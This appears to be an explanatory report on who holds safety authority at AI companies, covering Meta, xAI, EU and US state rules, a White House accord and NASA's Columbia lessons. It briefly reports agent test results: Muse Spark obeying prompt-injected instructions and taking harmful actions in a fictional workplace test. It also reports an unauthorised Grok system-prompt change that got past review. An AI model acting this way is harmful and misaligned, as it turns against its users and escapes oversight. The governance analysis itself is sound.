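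The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk have the main roles in this process. The chief AI officer oversees all testing and safeguards, supervises the director, and must make sure the director has enough staff, money and computing power. The director does the day-to-day work of carrying out the risk assessments, preparing the public reports and keeping the framework up to date.

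The framework is inconsistent about who makes the final decision. One passage lets the chief AI officer "or" the director ask for more tests, require better safeguards or approve the model. A later passage requires the chief AI officer's approval for deployment. The simplest way to reconcile them is to assume that the director can send a model back for more work but can't release it alone.

The director has no veto under either passage. If the director asks for another month to improve a filter and the chief AI officer thinks the filter is good enough, the chief AI officer can approve the release himself under the first passage, and his approval is the only one required under the second. The chief AI officer is also the director's boss. Anthropic's earlier policy, by contrast, required both the chief executive and a named officer to agree.

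The director may have more influence at an earlier stage. Before anyone adds safeguards, the chief AI officer and the director assign the model's risk level. If they rate the risk high, Meta can't release the model until it has shown that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. If this means they must agree on the rating, the director could refuse to sign a low one. The framework doesn't cover what happens when they disagree.

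Meta seems to have followed this process for Muse Spark, released in April 2026. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* identifies the holders of both posts as the key decision-makers on the model's risk level, and says they consulted the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams. They rated the model high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and moderate or lower afterwards. The high rating made the release conditional on safeguards, so the process had at least some effect.

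Wang was still chief AI officer that month, according to Kahn's *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (2026). The director is harder to identify because the framework and the governance section of the April report give only the title. Summer Yue, an alignment researcher, is a plausible candidate, because she was the contact for that report and IQ.wiki's *Summer Yue* calls her a director at Superintelligence Labs. But Meta's July report, *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), lists a different contact, Nathaniel Li, and a contact may only have coordinated the writing. The July report also has less on governance than the April one and doesn't mention either decision-maker by title.

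Above these two posts, Meta's board "provides oversight of the company's product and regulatory compliance". This is a general duty to supervise. The framework's section on accountability doesn't give the board or any committee the right to approve or stop a model. An internal governance team also reviews Meta's risk management from time to time.

In April Meta was still developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wished. All reports would go to the governance team, the chief AI officer and the director. A complaint that the chief AI officer had released a model against the rules would therefore go to him too. The governance team would also see it, which is some protection, but Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed a complaint about its responsible officer to go to a board member instead.

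### The delayed Muse launch

On 15 September 2026 Zuckerberg wrote on X that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes Muse as an advanced model, whereas Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) calls it Meta's personal AI agent. Infobae is probably right, since Meta had already released models in the Muse Spark line in April and July. Because an agent carries out tasks for its user, it can do damage that a chatbot can't.

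Zuckerberg did not specify who decided on the delay, writing only that "we" had done it as part of day-to-day work. Under the framework, Wang could have withheld his approval or demanded better safeguards, and the director could have asked for more tests. Zuckerberg could also have decided himself. He is Wang's superior, and Fortune has put his share of Meta's votes at 61%, so nobody at the company could easily have overruled him. Or the engineers may have found problems and everybody agreed that the agent wasn't ready, so no dispute reached any of the three.

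Zuckerberg cited no test results either, but Meta's reports on Muse Spark contain a plausible reason for caution. One danger for an agent is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or message and the agent obeys them instead of its user. In the April report, on a test called AgentDojo, such attacks succeeded on the first attempt 11.7% of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 2.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. In another test, which puts an agent under pressure in a fictional workplace, Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7% of the time.

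Meta wrote that these results were a baseline for future products, because its assistant could not yet use the outside tools that most of the attacks rely on. By July the new version's rates were 0.7% and 1.1%. A company that wanted to offer an agent in the spring would have had good reason to wait for results like these, and the timing roughly fits a delay of several months. But this is only an inference from the dates. No published account connects the test results to the delay, and Zuckerberg may have had other problems in mind.

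Zuckerberg also had a reason to mention the delay, because he was arguing that each company could slow down by itself. Days earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for the industry to coordinate its pace. Zuckerberg wrote that users won't want agents that disobey them and that companies are liable for the harm their models cause. The delay supports his argument if it set Meta back and safety was the real reason for it, but outsiders can't check either point. The framework requires Meta to give reasons for deploying a model, but the section on these reports doesn't require reasons for holding one back.

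### xAI's safety team, according to people who left

Musk merged xAI with his rocket company SpaceX in early 2026, and xAI became a wholly owned subsidiary. According to Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI’s Founding Team* (2026), the cofounder Jimmy Ba led AI safety at xAI until he announced his departure on 10 February 2026. Observer doesn't say when he took on the role or who succeeded him. Ba's research had helped shape Grok, so he was judging the safety of a model he had helped to build.

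Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, remained an adviser to xAI after Ba left. An outside adviser doesn't normally manage staff or approve releases, so his role doesn't show that anyone had replaced Ba.

Two former employees described the company to The Verge that month. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes one of them: "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company." According to this person, Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and pushed for a less restricted model. The other said many colleagues had become disillusioned with Grok's sexual content and lack of safety standards.

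"Zero safety" is an exaggeration if it means that nobody worked on safety, because Ba led safety work and at least one engineer was testing Grok for bias in 2025. It is more believable as a description of how little influence those people had. If the chief executive thinks of safeguards as censorship, the people who build them have little chance of winning an argument, whatever their titles. Neither former employee is named, though, and The Decoder's account does not give the team's size.

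Musk said that some of the departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", and that a fast-growing company's structure has to change, but neither statement answers the complaint about safety.

Devin Kim, an engineer who tested Grok for bias, left xAI in September 2025 and sued the company and SpaceX in June 2026, claiming that xAI had dismissed him for raising safety concerns. He now heads an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). In Kim's complaint, as summarised by Сизов (2026) in *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*, he says he repeatedly objected that xAI wasn't prioritising safety, and feared that Grok might encourage discrimination or spread information about weapons of mass destruction. After Grok compared itself to Hitler in public posts in July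 2025, Kim worked on reassessing its political bias.

By this account, Kim could warn people before a failure and study the model afterward, but he couldn't get xAI to change its priorities in between. The account is one side's allegations in a lawsuit, and xAI and SpaceX had not commented when 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026) reported the case.

xAI's written policy may give safety staff a clearer role. In a draft of its risk management framework from February 2025, the company said it intended to designate "risk owners", for example one each for weapons of mass destruction, cyber risks and loss of control. That is a sensible way to make people accountable, but an intention to appoint owners doesn't show that xAI appointed any. It is unclear whether the framework now in force names them, or whether they kept their roles after the merger.

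### A change to Grok that bypassed review

An incident in May 2025 shows how easily someone at xAI could change Grok's behaviour. Grok answers questions on X, Musk's social network. For some hours on 14 May, it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions.

xAI explained the next day that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it reads a user's question. The change told Grok how to respond on a political topic. xAI had a review process for such changes, but whoever made this one had got round it. The company did not name the person. It promised further checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of the prompts.

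So the software did not enforce the rule. Retraining a model takes time and many people, whereas a new line in the system prompt affects every conversation almost at once. At that point, an employee with the right access had more immediate power over what Grok said than a safety team that could only advise.

If the new checks work, they prevent an employee from acting alone, but they don't limit a chief executive who wants a less restricted model, as one of the former employees said Musk did, because he can have the change approved.

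### Who holds which power at Meta and xAI

In the table, "not published" means Meta's framework and model reports describe the post or body without giving the detail. "Unclear" means the public accounts above don't settle the question, so xAI may have an answer and may even have published it.

| | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety head | Director of alignment and risk; name not published | Jimmy Ba until February 2026; successor unclear |
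| That person's manager | Chief AI officer (Alexandr Wang in April 2026) | Unclear; presumably Elon Musk in Ba's case |
| Release decision-maker | Chief AI officer; one passage also allows the director to approve | Unclear |
| Board body | Full board, with general oversight of compliance; any committee for AI safety not published | Unclear since the merger with SpaceX |

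## What laws and codes require of the people in charge of safety

Outsiders know little about who runs safety at Meta or xAI, partly because hardly any rules require companies to tell them. But AI companies' internal workings now fall partly under a European code of practice, laws in three American states, and an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

A hypothetical staff change makes these rules easier to compare. Linden's head of safety, who reported to the board's risk committee, resigns. Linden names an interim head, who reports to the head of research instead. In this example, Linden is large enough for all these rules to apply and sells its models in Europe. Must Linden tell anyone about the change, and may a regulator object?

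### The EU code's four responsibilities

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Companies can meet those duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or in another way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's safety and security chapter was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it.

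The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the code's text. Under Commitment 8, signatories define clear responsibilities for managing systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation". The code presumes that a company has done this if it assigns four responsibilities as follows.

| Responsibility | Task | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
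| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Executives who also run research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | Help and check the owners, and assess risks | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who runs neither research nor product development |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

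This is close to the three lines model. The strictest wording concerns the monitoring executive, who "must not also be responsible" for the work that creates the risk. A company can organise itself differently and still argue that its responsibilities are clear and suit its structure, but it then can't rely on the presumption.

The code also allows safety staff to sit in the research department. Under the code, someone like the head of research would own the risks, so the people who build safeguards can sensibly work under that person. The presumption requires only that another executive, outside research and product, do the monitoring.

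Such an executive is hard to find in the companies' published accounts. At OpenAI, Mia Glaese could own risks as vice-president of research and safety, but she might not qualify as the monitor, depending on how much research she manages. The same doubt applied to Jared Kaplan at Anthropic, who was both chief science officer and Responsible Scaling Officer. Meta's director of alignment and risk reports to the chief AI officer. Any of these companies may have given the monitoring role to a legal or compliance executive without announcing it.

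Under Commitment 8, signatories also ensure that their management bodies oversee how much staff, money, information and computing power go to the people with these responsibilities. OpenAI's Superalignment team had trouble getting computing power. The code would have required the company's top management to oversee the team's share, but it sets no amount, so executives could have turned down the same requests and called what the team did receive appropriate.

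Finally, signatories promise a healthy risk culture. The code gives examples of possible signs, including "sufficient independence" for staff who assess risks and no retaliation against people who inform the authorities. A company does not have to show all of them.

### What European regulators would learn about Linden

A signatory's safety framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility for risk. The company must keep that description up to date and, within five business days of confirming a new version, give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

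If Linden's framework states that the head of safety reports to the risk committee, the new reporting line makes it inaccurate, and Linden has to update it and send the update to the AI Office. The five days run from the date Linden confirms the new text, not from the day the interim head starts work. If the framework mentions only "the head of safety", Linden could reasonably conclude that nothing in it has changed. Commitment 8 doesn't mention interim heads or vacant posts.

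A signatory must also reassess its framework at least once a year after its model goes on the market, and sooner if it has reason to believe that the framework, or the company's adherence to it, has materially weakened. A safety post left empty for months might be such a reason, but the company is the first to judge whether it is.

The AI Office learns more when a company releases a model, because the company must then submit a report that includes how it decided to go ahead. If OpenAI followed the code when it released Astra in Europe, the AI Office may have a better account of that decision than anything OpenAI has published.

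On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which include requests for information, access to models and recalls. It could therefore ask Linden why its arrangement is appropriate for the risks, but Commitment 8 does not let the Commission approve or reject an appointment.

The Commission's August 2025 list of the code's signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta publicly refused to sign, although the AI Act still applies to Meta. By December 2026, no enforcement case about how a company assigns responsibility for safety seems to have become public. The Commission may have asked questions privately, since it does not have to announce requests for information. It may also have lacked the staff to ask many. In 2025, the chairs who led the drafting of the code wrote that the AI Office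 had few staff and that they were constantly working to urgent deadlines. The chairs backed a proposal to expand the office's safety unit to 100 people.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, puts its main duties on large frontier developers, which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). Others have probably met them since, because revenue and training runs have both grown quickly.

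Each of these companies must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists ten subjects on which the company must describe its approach. Only the ninth, "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", concerns who is in charge. The list doesn't require a head of safety or specify whom such a person should report to.

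If Linden makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law doesn't define the term. If the framework says the head of safety reports to the board, changing that to the research department would seem to qualify. If the framework doesn't mention the reporting line, Linden can change it without modifying the framework.

The state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives him no power to reject a structure because he thinks it unwise. A company that describes its safety posts precisely is legally required to keep them as described or publish a change, so companies have an incentive to use vague terms such as "senior leadership" that leave them free to change the posts.

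In OpenAI's governance document of May 2026, for example, the wording affects what happens when a post changes hands or is abolished. The document lists the heads of safety systems and preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it. Saachi Jain could presumably propose changes as interim head, so her appointment required no new text. If OpenAI abolished the post of head of preparedness, the document would be wrong, and the company would have to decide whether correcting it was a material change.

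SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This arguably covers OpenAI's denial that it had disbanded the Preparedness team, though the denial may well be accurate. Calling Jain "head of safety" without the word "interim" is presumably too minor to count. Nothing public suggests that the attorney general has examined either statement.

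### Reporting a danger under California law

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish such an employee for reporting that it has violated the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, as long as the employee has reasonable cause to believe so. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. A catastrophic risk is a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

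In court, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Companies therefore have good reason to record why they dismiss someone.

A large developer must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. It must update the employee every month on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in the report. OpenAI's own policy sets no deadline and lets the Compliance team decide what reaches the board. SB 53 fills both gaps for concerns serious enough to fall under it, though a quarterly report may come long after the launch in question.

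These rules would help the staff at Linden only a little. A tester who complained that the interim head now reports to research would be objecting to a change in reporting lines, which isn't a specific danger. She would have a stronger case if the change violated the published framework, or if the research chief had withheld a test result that showed a danger.

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed around 1 October 2026 would have no protection under this section for talking to METR or Redwood Research, because SB 53 doesn't list either as a recipient. The section might protect what they told managers, but only if that information revealed a danger or violation of the required kind. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits the law with recognising that employees need a secure channel, but finds its protections inadequate.

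### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally went further than SB 53. It required developers to "designate senior compliance personnel" in their safety protocols, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The legislature then amended the law to match California's more closely, and companies now have to describe their internal governance instead. The original wording would probably have allowed Linden's interim head, since a company can designate someone temporarily, but it would have prevented the company from leaving the post empty without naming a substitute.

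The final version of New York's RAISE Act gives a new state office the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The office could perhaps ask companies for more detail about who holds which post. The extent of its authority is unclear, and the office is unlikely to have used it before the law takes effect.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also requires a framework that covers internal governance (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). It is the first state law to require an annual independent audit. From 2028, an outside auditor will check whether a large developer complies with the act and assess its internal controls for compliance (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" of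 the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

An auditor could learn things about Linden that its framework doesn't show. If the framework makes the head of safety responsible for approving test reports, the auditor can ask whether the interim head has approved any or whether the head of research has been signing them. But the auditor assesses the company against the act and the company's own framework, so an auditor who disliked the reporting line would have no clear basis for objecting to it. The public might also see none of this in a high-level summary.

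Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the act. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The act also gives companies stronger duties on internal whistleblowing than California and New York do, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

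California passed laws in autumn 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors. The laws concern people outside the companies, so they affect internal safety heads mainly by influencing who may one day inspect their work.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of SpaceX (for xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page with four layers of control:

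1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, for instance for biological and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

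The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It states only that turning the promises into law may make sense "over time". It also does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards, which Crowell & Moring thinks could raise antitrust concerns.

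The companies had done little in public to carry out the accord before they met administration officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date. It is unclear whether existing safety teams count as the internal team. If they do, OpenAI and Anthropic could meet much of the accord with bodies they already have, while Meta, which has disclosed no board committee for AI safety, would probably have to create one.

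The board committee is the accord's most useful element for Linden. According to the published descriptions, the accord requires the auditor and the committee to be independent, but not the internal team, so the interim head could run that team under the head of research. But the committee would receive the team's reports, which would give her some of the access to directors that her predecessor had.

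| Instrument | Must Linden tell anyone? | May a regulator object? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | The AI Office, if the framework needs updating | It may question the arrangement, but can't reject an appointment |
| SB 53 | The public, if the framework changes materially | Only to a breach of the law or of Linden's own framework |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Probably as in California | Probably as in California, unless the new office makes stricter rules |
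| SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The auditor, if the change affects compliance or internal controls | Only to a breach of the act |
| White House accord | Nobody | No |

Linden could therefore legally make the change without announcing it, as long as its framework was vague enough. OpenAI is a partial exception, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions on its restructuring that cover its board's safety committee. As far as is known, those conditions don't cover who manages the safety teams.

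### Whether rules should prescribe the structure

Developers have mostly supported rules that require them to disclose their safety arrangements but let them choose what those arrangements are. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 as a "trust-but-verify" approach and praised how well it matched existing voluntary practice, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. At the White House signing, Mark Zuckerberg stressed layers of auditing and controls, and the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Neither statement addresses whom a head of safety should report to.

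There is a fair case for leaving that open. OpenAI rearranged its safety teams at least twice in the summer of 2026, and a legislature could not have known which arrangement would work. A company could also satisfy a rule about structure by appointing a chief risk officer whom nobody listens to. Schuett found no high-quality evidence that the three lines model reduces risk, and the EU code's arrangement resembles a variation on that model.

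A law that only requires disclosure depends on what companies choose to disclose. California's legislature found that not all developers were reporting consistently and sufficiently. SB 53 therefore requires companies to describe their internal governance, but they can do so in a sentence or two. Lawmakers can evidently be more specific, since rules for large banks specify a chief risk officer and protect the post.

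Some critics focus on the auditors instead. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord has a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from stricter rules on who may do this work. Her question is still a good one, because an auditor may be reluctant to report that the safety head lacks authority if the company selected the auditor and no one has approved its methods.

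Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that includes provisions for strong corporate governance and independent evaluation. Lawmakers who don't want to dictate reporting lines could still require a company to notify a regulator when a senior safety post changes hands, becomes vacant or gets an interim holder, and to name the holder's manager. Such a notice would cost a company almost nothing. It would also have answered several questions about OpenAI's July reorganisation for which the only evidence is leaked memos and a spokesperson's wording.

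## Should safety staff report to the people who build the models?

The law mostly leaves AI companies free to choose reporting lines. The table shows what the five companies have chosen, based on public evidence. Several entries predate the reorganisations of summer 2026, and "unclear" means public sources do not establish the answer.

| Company | Most senior safety post | That person's manager | Who decides releases | Who holds a veto | Board body |
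|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Vice-president of research and safety (Mia Glaese, July 2026) | Probably the chief research officer, Mark Chen | Chief executive or his delegate | Safety and Security Committee, over releases | Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer (probably Jared Kaplan, also chief science officer) | Not published; presumably the chief executive | Chief executive, with others' approval for large advances | The officer until February 2026, and probably since for large advances; board and Trust if the case relies on marginal risk | Safety and risk committee; powers unclear |
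| Google DeepMind | No single post known; Anca Dragan led the safety teams in 2024 | Unclear; possibly Koray Kavukcuoglu | Launch Review forum, for models | An unnamed body that accepts or rejects the remaining risk | None known with power over launches |
| Meta | Director of alignment and risk (name not published) | Chief AI officer (Alexandr Wang, April 2026) | Chief AI officer | No separate veto published | Full board, with general oversight |
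| xAI | Jimmy Ba until February 2026; successor unclear | Presumably Elon Musk, in Ba's case | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Public accounts don't clearly place any of these safety heads outside the groups that build the models. Glaese works in OpenAI's research department, Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, Meta's director works for the executive in charge of its models, and Ba helped build Grok. Google is a partial exception because it planned to move its responsibility staff out of DeepMind, but nothing public suggests those staff approve releases.

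Reporting lines are a poor guide to who can stop a release. OpenAI put safety under research, yet its board's committee has the clearest veto among the five companies. Meta has a similar reporting line and no separate veto. None of the five has publicly given a veto to a named person whose only job is safety. Moving a head of safety to another department would therefore change how candid she can be with her superiors, but it wouldn't by itself let her stop a release.

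### Grades from outside experts

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies' safety practices twice a year in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). In the July edition, Anthropic got a B for governance, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Seven outside experts read the evidence on each company and graded it in six categories covering 37 indicators. They chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute published only their average grades.

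These grades are little evidence of how reporting lines work. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth covers the company's structure and mandate. A company whose head of safety began reporting to the board instead of the research chief might well keep the same grade. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, five weeks before news of OpenAI's July reorganisation.

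xAI did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Since most of the evidence is public, a secretive company is likely to get a low grade whether its practices are bad or merely hidden.

The Future of Life Institute's written recommendations are more useful here. It wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. It could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives, and it recommends that the company have an executive risk officer. At xAI it found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. This fits the table but only weakly confirms it, because the institute relied on much the same public documents.

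The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that Meta's framework was unclear about decision-making authority. Meta's April 2026 framework is still inconsistent on this point. The institute still listed the summer edition of the index among its recent projects in early December, and no later edition seems to have come out.

### The argument for integration

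Chen justified OpenAI's merger mainly by the need to coordinate safety work with faster training. A fuller argument for integration is that safety staff need early access to models, influence over training and the trust of researchers, and that they are most likely to get these by working in the same department as those researchers, under the same boss.

Early access matters partly because it helps testers know where to look. A tester who knows that researchers rewarded a model for finishing long coding jobs will check whether it fakes the results, which someone who receives the finished model with a short description might not think to do.

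But safety staff don't need to share a boss with the model builders to get access. METR's evaluators have access at Anthropic without working for the company, and a company could give its own staff fuller and more secure access without putting them under the head of research.

A written right of access has one weakness, because people can only ask for things they know exist. Researchers change training runs in a chat message or over lunch, and no rule can ensure that a separate department hears about every change. This is a good reason for safety staff to sit with the researchers, but a weaker one for letting the head of research set safety staff's pay.

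The strongest argument for having safety staff report to the people who build the models is that it gives them influence over training. A model that doesn't try to deceive its users is safer than a deceptive model with a filter on top, and only the people who train a model can keep it from trying to deceive. A research executive can order a change to the training data that a head of safety outside the research organization could only request.

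Safety staff who help shape a model later have to judge their own work. A researcher who has spent four months making a model more honest knows more about its honesty than anyone else, but may be the last person to notice that the method has failed. Doing the first job well makes her less independent in the second. That is a reason not to let her decide alone whether the model is ready, though not a reason to keep her out of research.

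Trust matters because researchers share half-formed worries with colleagues but tell inspectors only what they are required to. Those worries include some of the most useful information about a model, such as a remark that its scores improved too quickly. Some safety experts had a related concern about Superalignment being a separate team.

Trust can also make reviewers lenient, since few people enjoy delaying their friends' work. Putting safety staff and researchers in the same department doesn't guarantee trust. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang, citing a breach of trust, less than three months after it put safety under research.

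The premises are all plausible, but they mostly support having safety staff work beside researchers from early on. They give less support to letting the head of research control the budget and careers of everyone who judges the models.

### The argument for independence

The argument against having safety staff report to the people who build the models is that a manager with launch targets would control the reviewer's budget and career, and that managers soften bad news as they pass it up.

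The first premise matters even if nobody threatens a reviewer. Suppose a tester asks for two weeks on a thousand chips but gets only one because the next model needs them. She runs half the tests and accurately reports that she found nothing serious. Or suppose she delays two launches in a year, and the executive responsible for those launches then decides whether to promote her. Even if he tries hard to be fair, her colleagues may hesitate to delay a third.

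A defender of integration can reply that moving the head of safety out of the research organization doesn't remove this conflict of interest, because the chief executive wants launches too, perhaps more than the head of research does. At OpenAI, if the head of safety systems reported to Altman, she would work directly under the man who makes the final decision.

A separate safety department can also be easy to underfund. A chief executive looking for savings may see it as a cost, while a research chief has some reason to protect a team that improves his models. The staff Google planned to move out of DeepMind feared they would lose independence.

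This reply shows that moving safety staff out of the research department isn't enough. It doesn't refute the premise, because a company can protect a reviewer's pay, funding and job in any department, for instance by giving the board control of them. The reply is strongest against companies that would move safety staff on the organisation chart and change nothing else.

The invented company Harrow is the clearest example of the claim about bad news. Four test numbers reached its chief executive as one reassuring line. Every manager between a tester and the chief executive has to shorten the tester's report. If they all want to launch, they are likely to cut the caveats first, so the report can mislead the chief executive without anyone lying.

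A serious objection to an independent head of safety is that she may overstate the risks to directors, who can't read every test log and have to rely on a summary. People will blame her if a model causes harm, but nobody will thank her for a launch that goes well, so she has an incentive to warn about everything. A committee that hears 20 alarms a year and sees no disaster may ignore a later warning that turns out to be right.

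Companies can reduce both distortions by sending directors the head of safety's summary and the research chief's reply together, with the test numbers attached. This takes more of the directors' time, and they still need help interpreting the numbers. But it seems less dangerous for directors to receive an exaggerated warning, which the research chief can answer, than to miss a serious one.

### What investigators found at NASA

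In January 2003 a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the shuttle's wing. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth about two weeks later, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) attributes the accident to NASA's organisational culture and structure as much as to the foam.

The shuttle programme paid for most of the work of the safety staff who oversaw it, and its budget affected how much of that work it could buy. The investigators concluded that this made it harder for the staff to give independent advice. At the Johnson Space Center, one division chief advised the programme's manager on safety and also represented the centre and NASA headquarters at important points in the safety process. When he ran the pre-launch safety review, he had to give an independent assessment of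 his own activities. Kaplan may have a similar problem at Anthropic.

Warnings about the danger became less detailed as they moved up the hierarchy. Foam had struck earlier shuttles, and after enough safe returns managers treated it as a maintenance issue. When engineers asked for pictures of Columbia in orbit, managers refused, so the engineers had to prove the shuttle was in danger without the evidence that could have shown it. Their briefing took 40 minutes, but the managers running the mission heard only a three-minute summary. One slide in the briefing mentioned, only near the bottom, that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the data used to calibrate the damage estimates. The safety staff in these groups were largely silent.

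NASA at first told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but they found that the programme did not work that way. Outsiders should be careful with an AI company's claim that anybody can raise a concern or stop a job, unless there is evidence that people have done so when a launch depended on it.

Reporting directly to NASA's administrator had not made the agency's safety staff independent either. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to the administrator and have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office that July, but its head never got that authority, and safety work still depended on other programmes and centres for money. Reviewers criticised the lack of independence again in 1990, 1999 and 2002.

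Some of the findings support integration. The investigators wrote that system safety engineering was separate from mainstream engineering and not vigorous enough to influence the shuttle's design. They admired the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, where safety is the job of the engineers who own the technical requirements and isn't left to a separate oversight office. Those engineers are independent of the managers responsible for cost and schedule.

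The investigators therefore recommended an independent technical authority, paid for by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Only this authority could grant exceptions to technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. The investigators also wanted NASA's headquarters safety office to have its own money and direct authority over all the shuttle's safety staff.

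### What NASA changed

NASA gave the technical authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to experts called warrant holders. They did not report to programme managers or depend on programme money. They had the same authority as a programme manager on questions of human safety, and headquarters settled disagreements between the two. A task group that reviewed the changes judged, in a status report carried by SpaceRef, that NASA had met the intent of the recommendations on management. NASA also set up an Engineering and Safety Center to do independent tests and reviews.

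In 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA began moving the authority from individual warrant holders to the existing engineering departments at its centres. Those departments still reported to the administrator through a different chain from the programme managers.

Under Griffin's plan, three groups had to certify a flight. The technical authority certified that the requirements were good enough for safe operation, the programme manager certified that the programme had met them, and the safety office certified that the manager had complied. This let engineers work closely with a programme without its manager controlling them, which is close to what both sides in the AI debate want. But NASA soon revised the arrangement, which suggests that independent authority is hard to organise even after an accident has convinced everybody that it is needed.

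An AI company would have trouble copying NASA's independent authority. NASA had detailed technical requirements, which the authority could control and refuse exceptions to. There is no comparable agreement on how often a model may give dangerous help with a pathogen. An independent authority at an AI company would have to invent many of its requirements, probably with advice from the researchers it was supposed to check.

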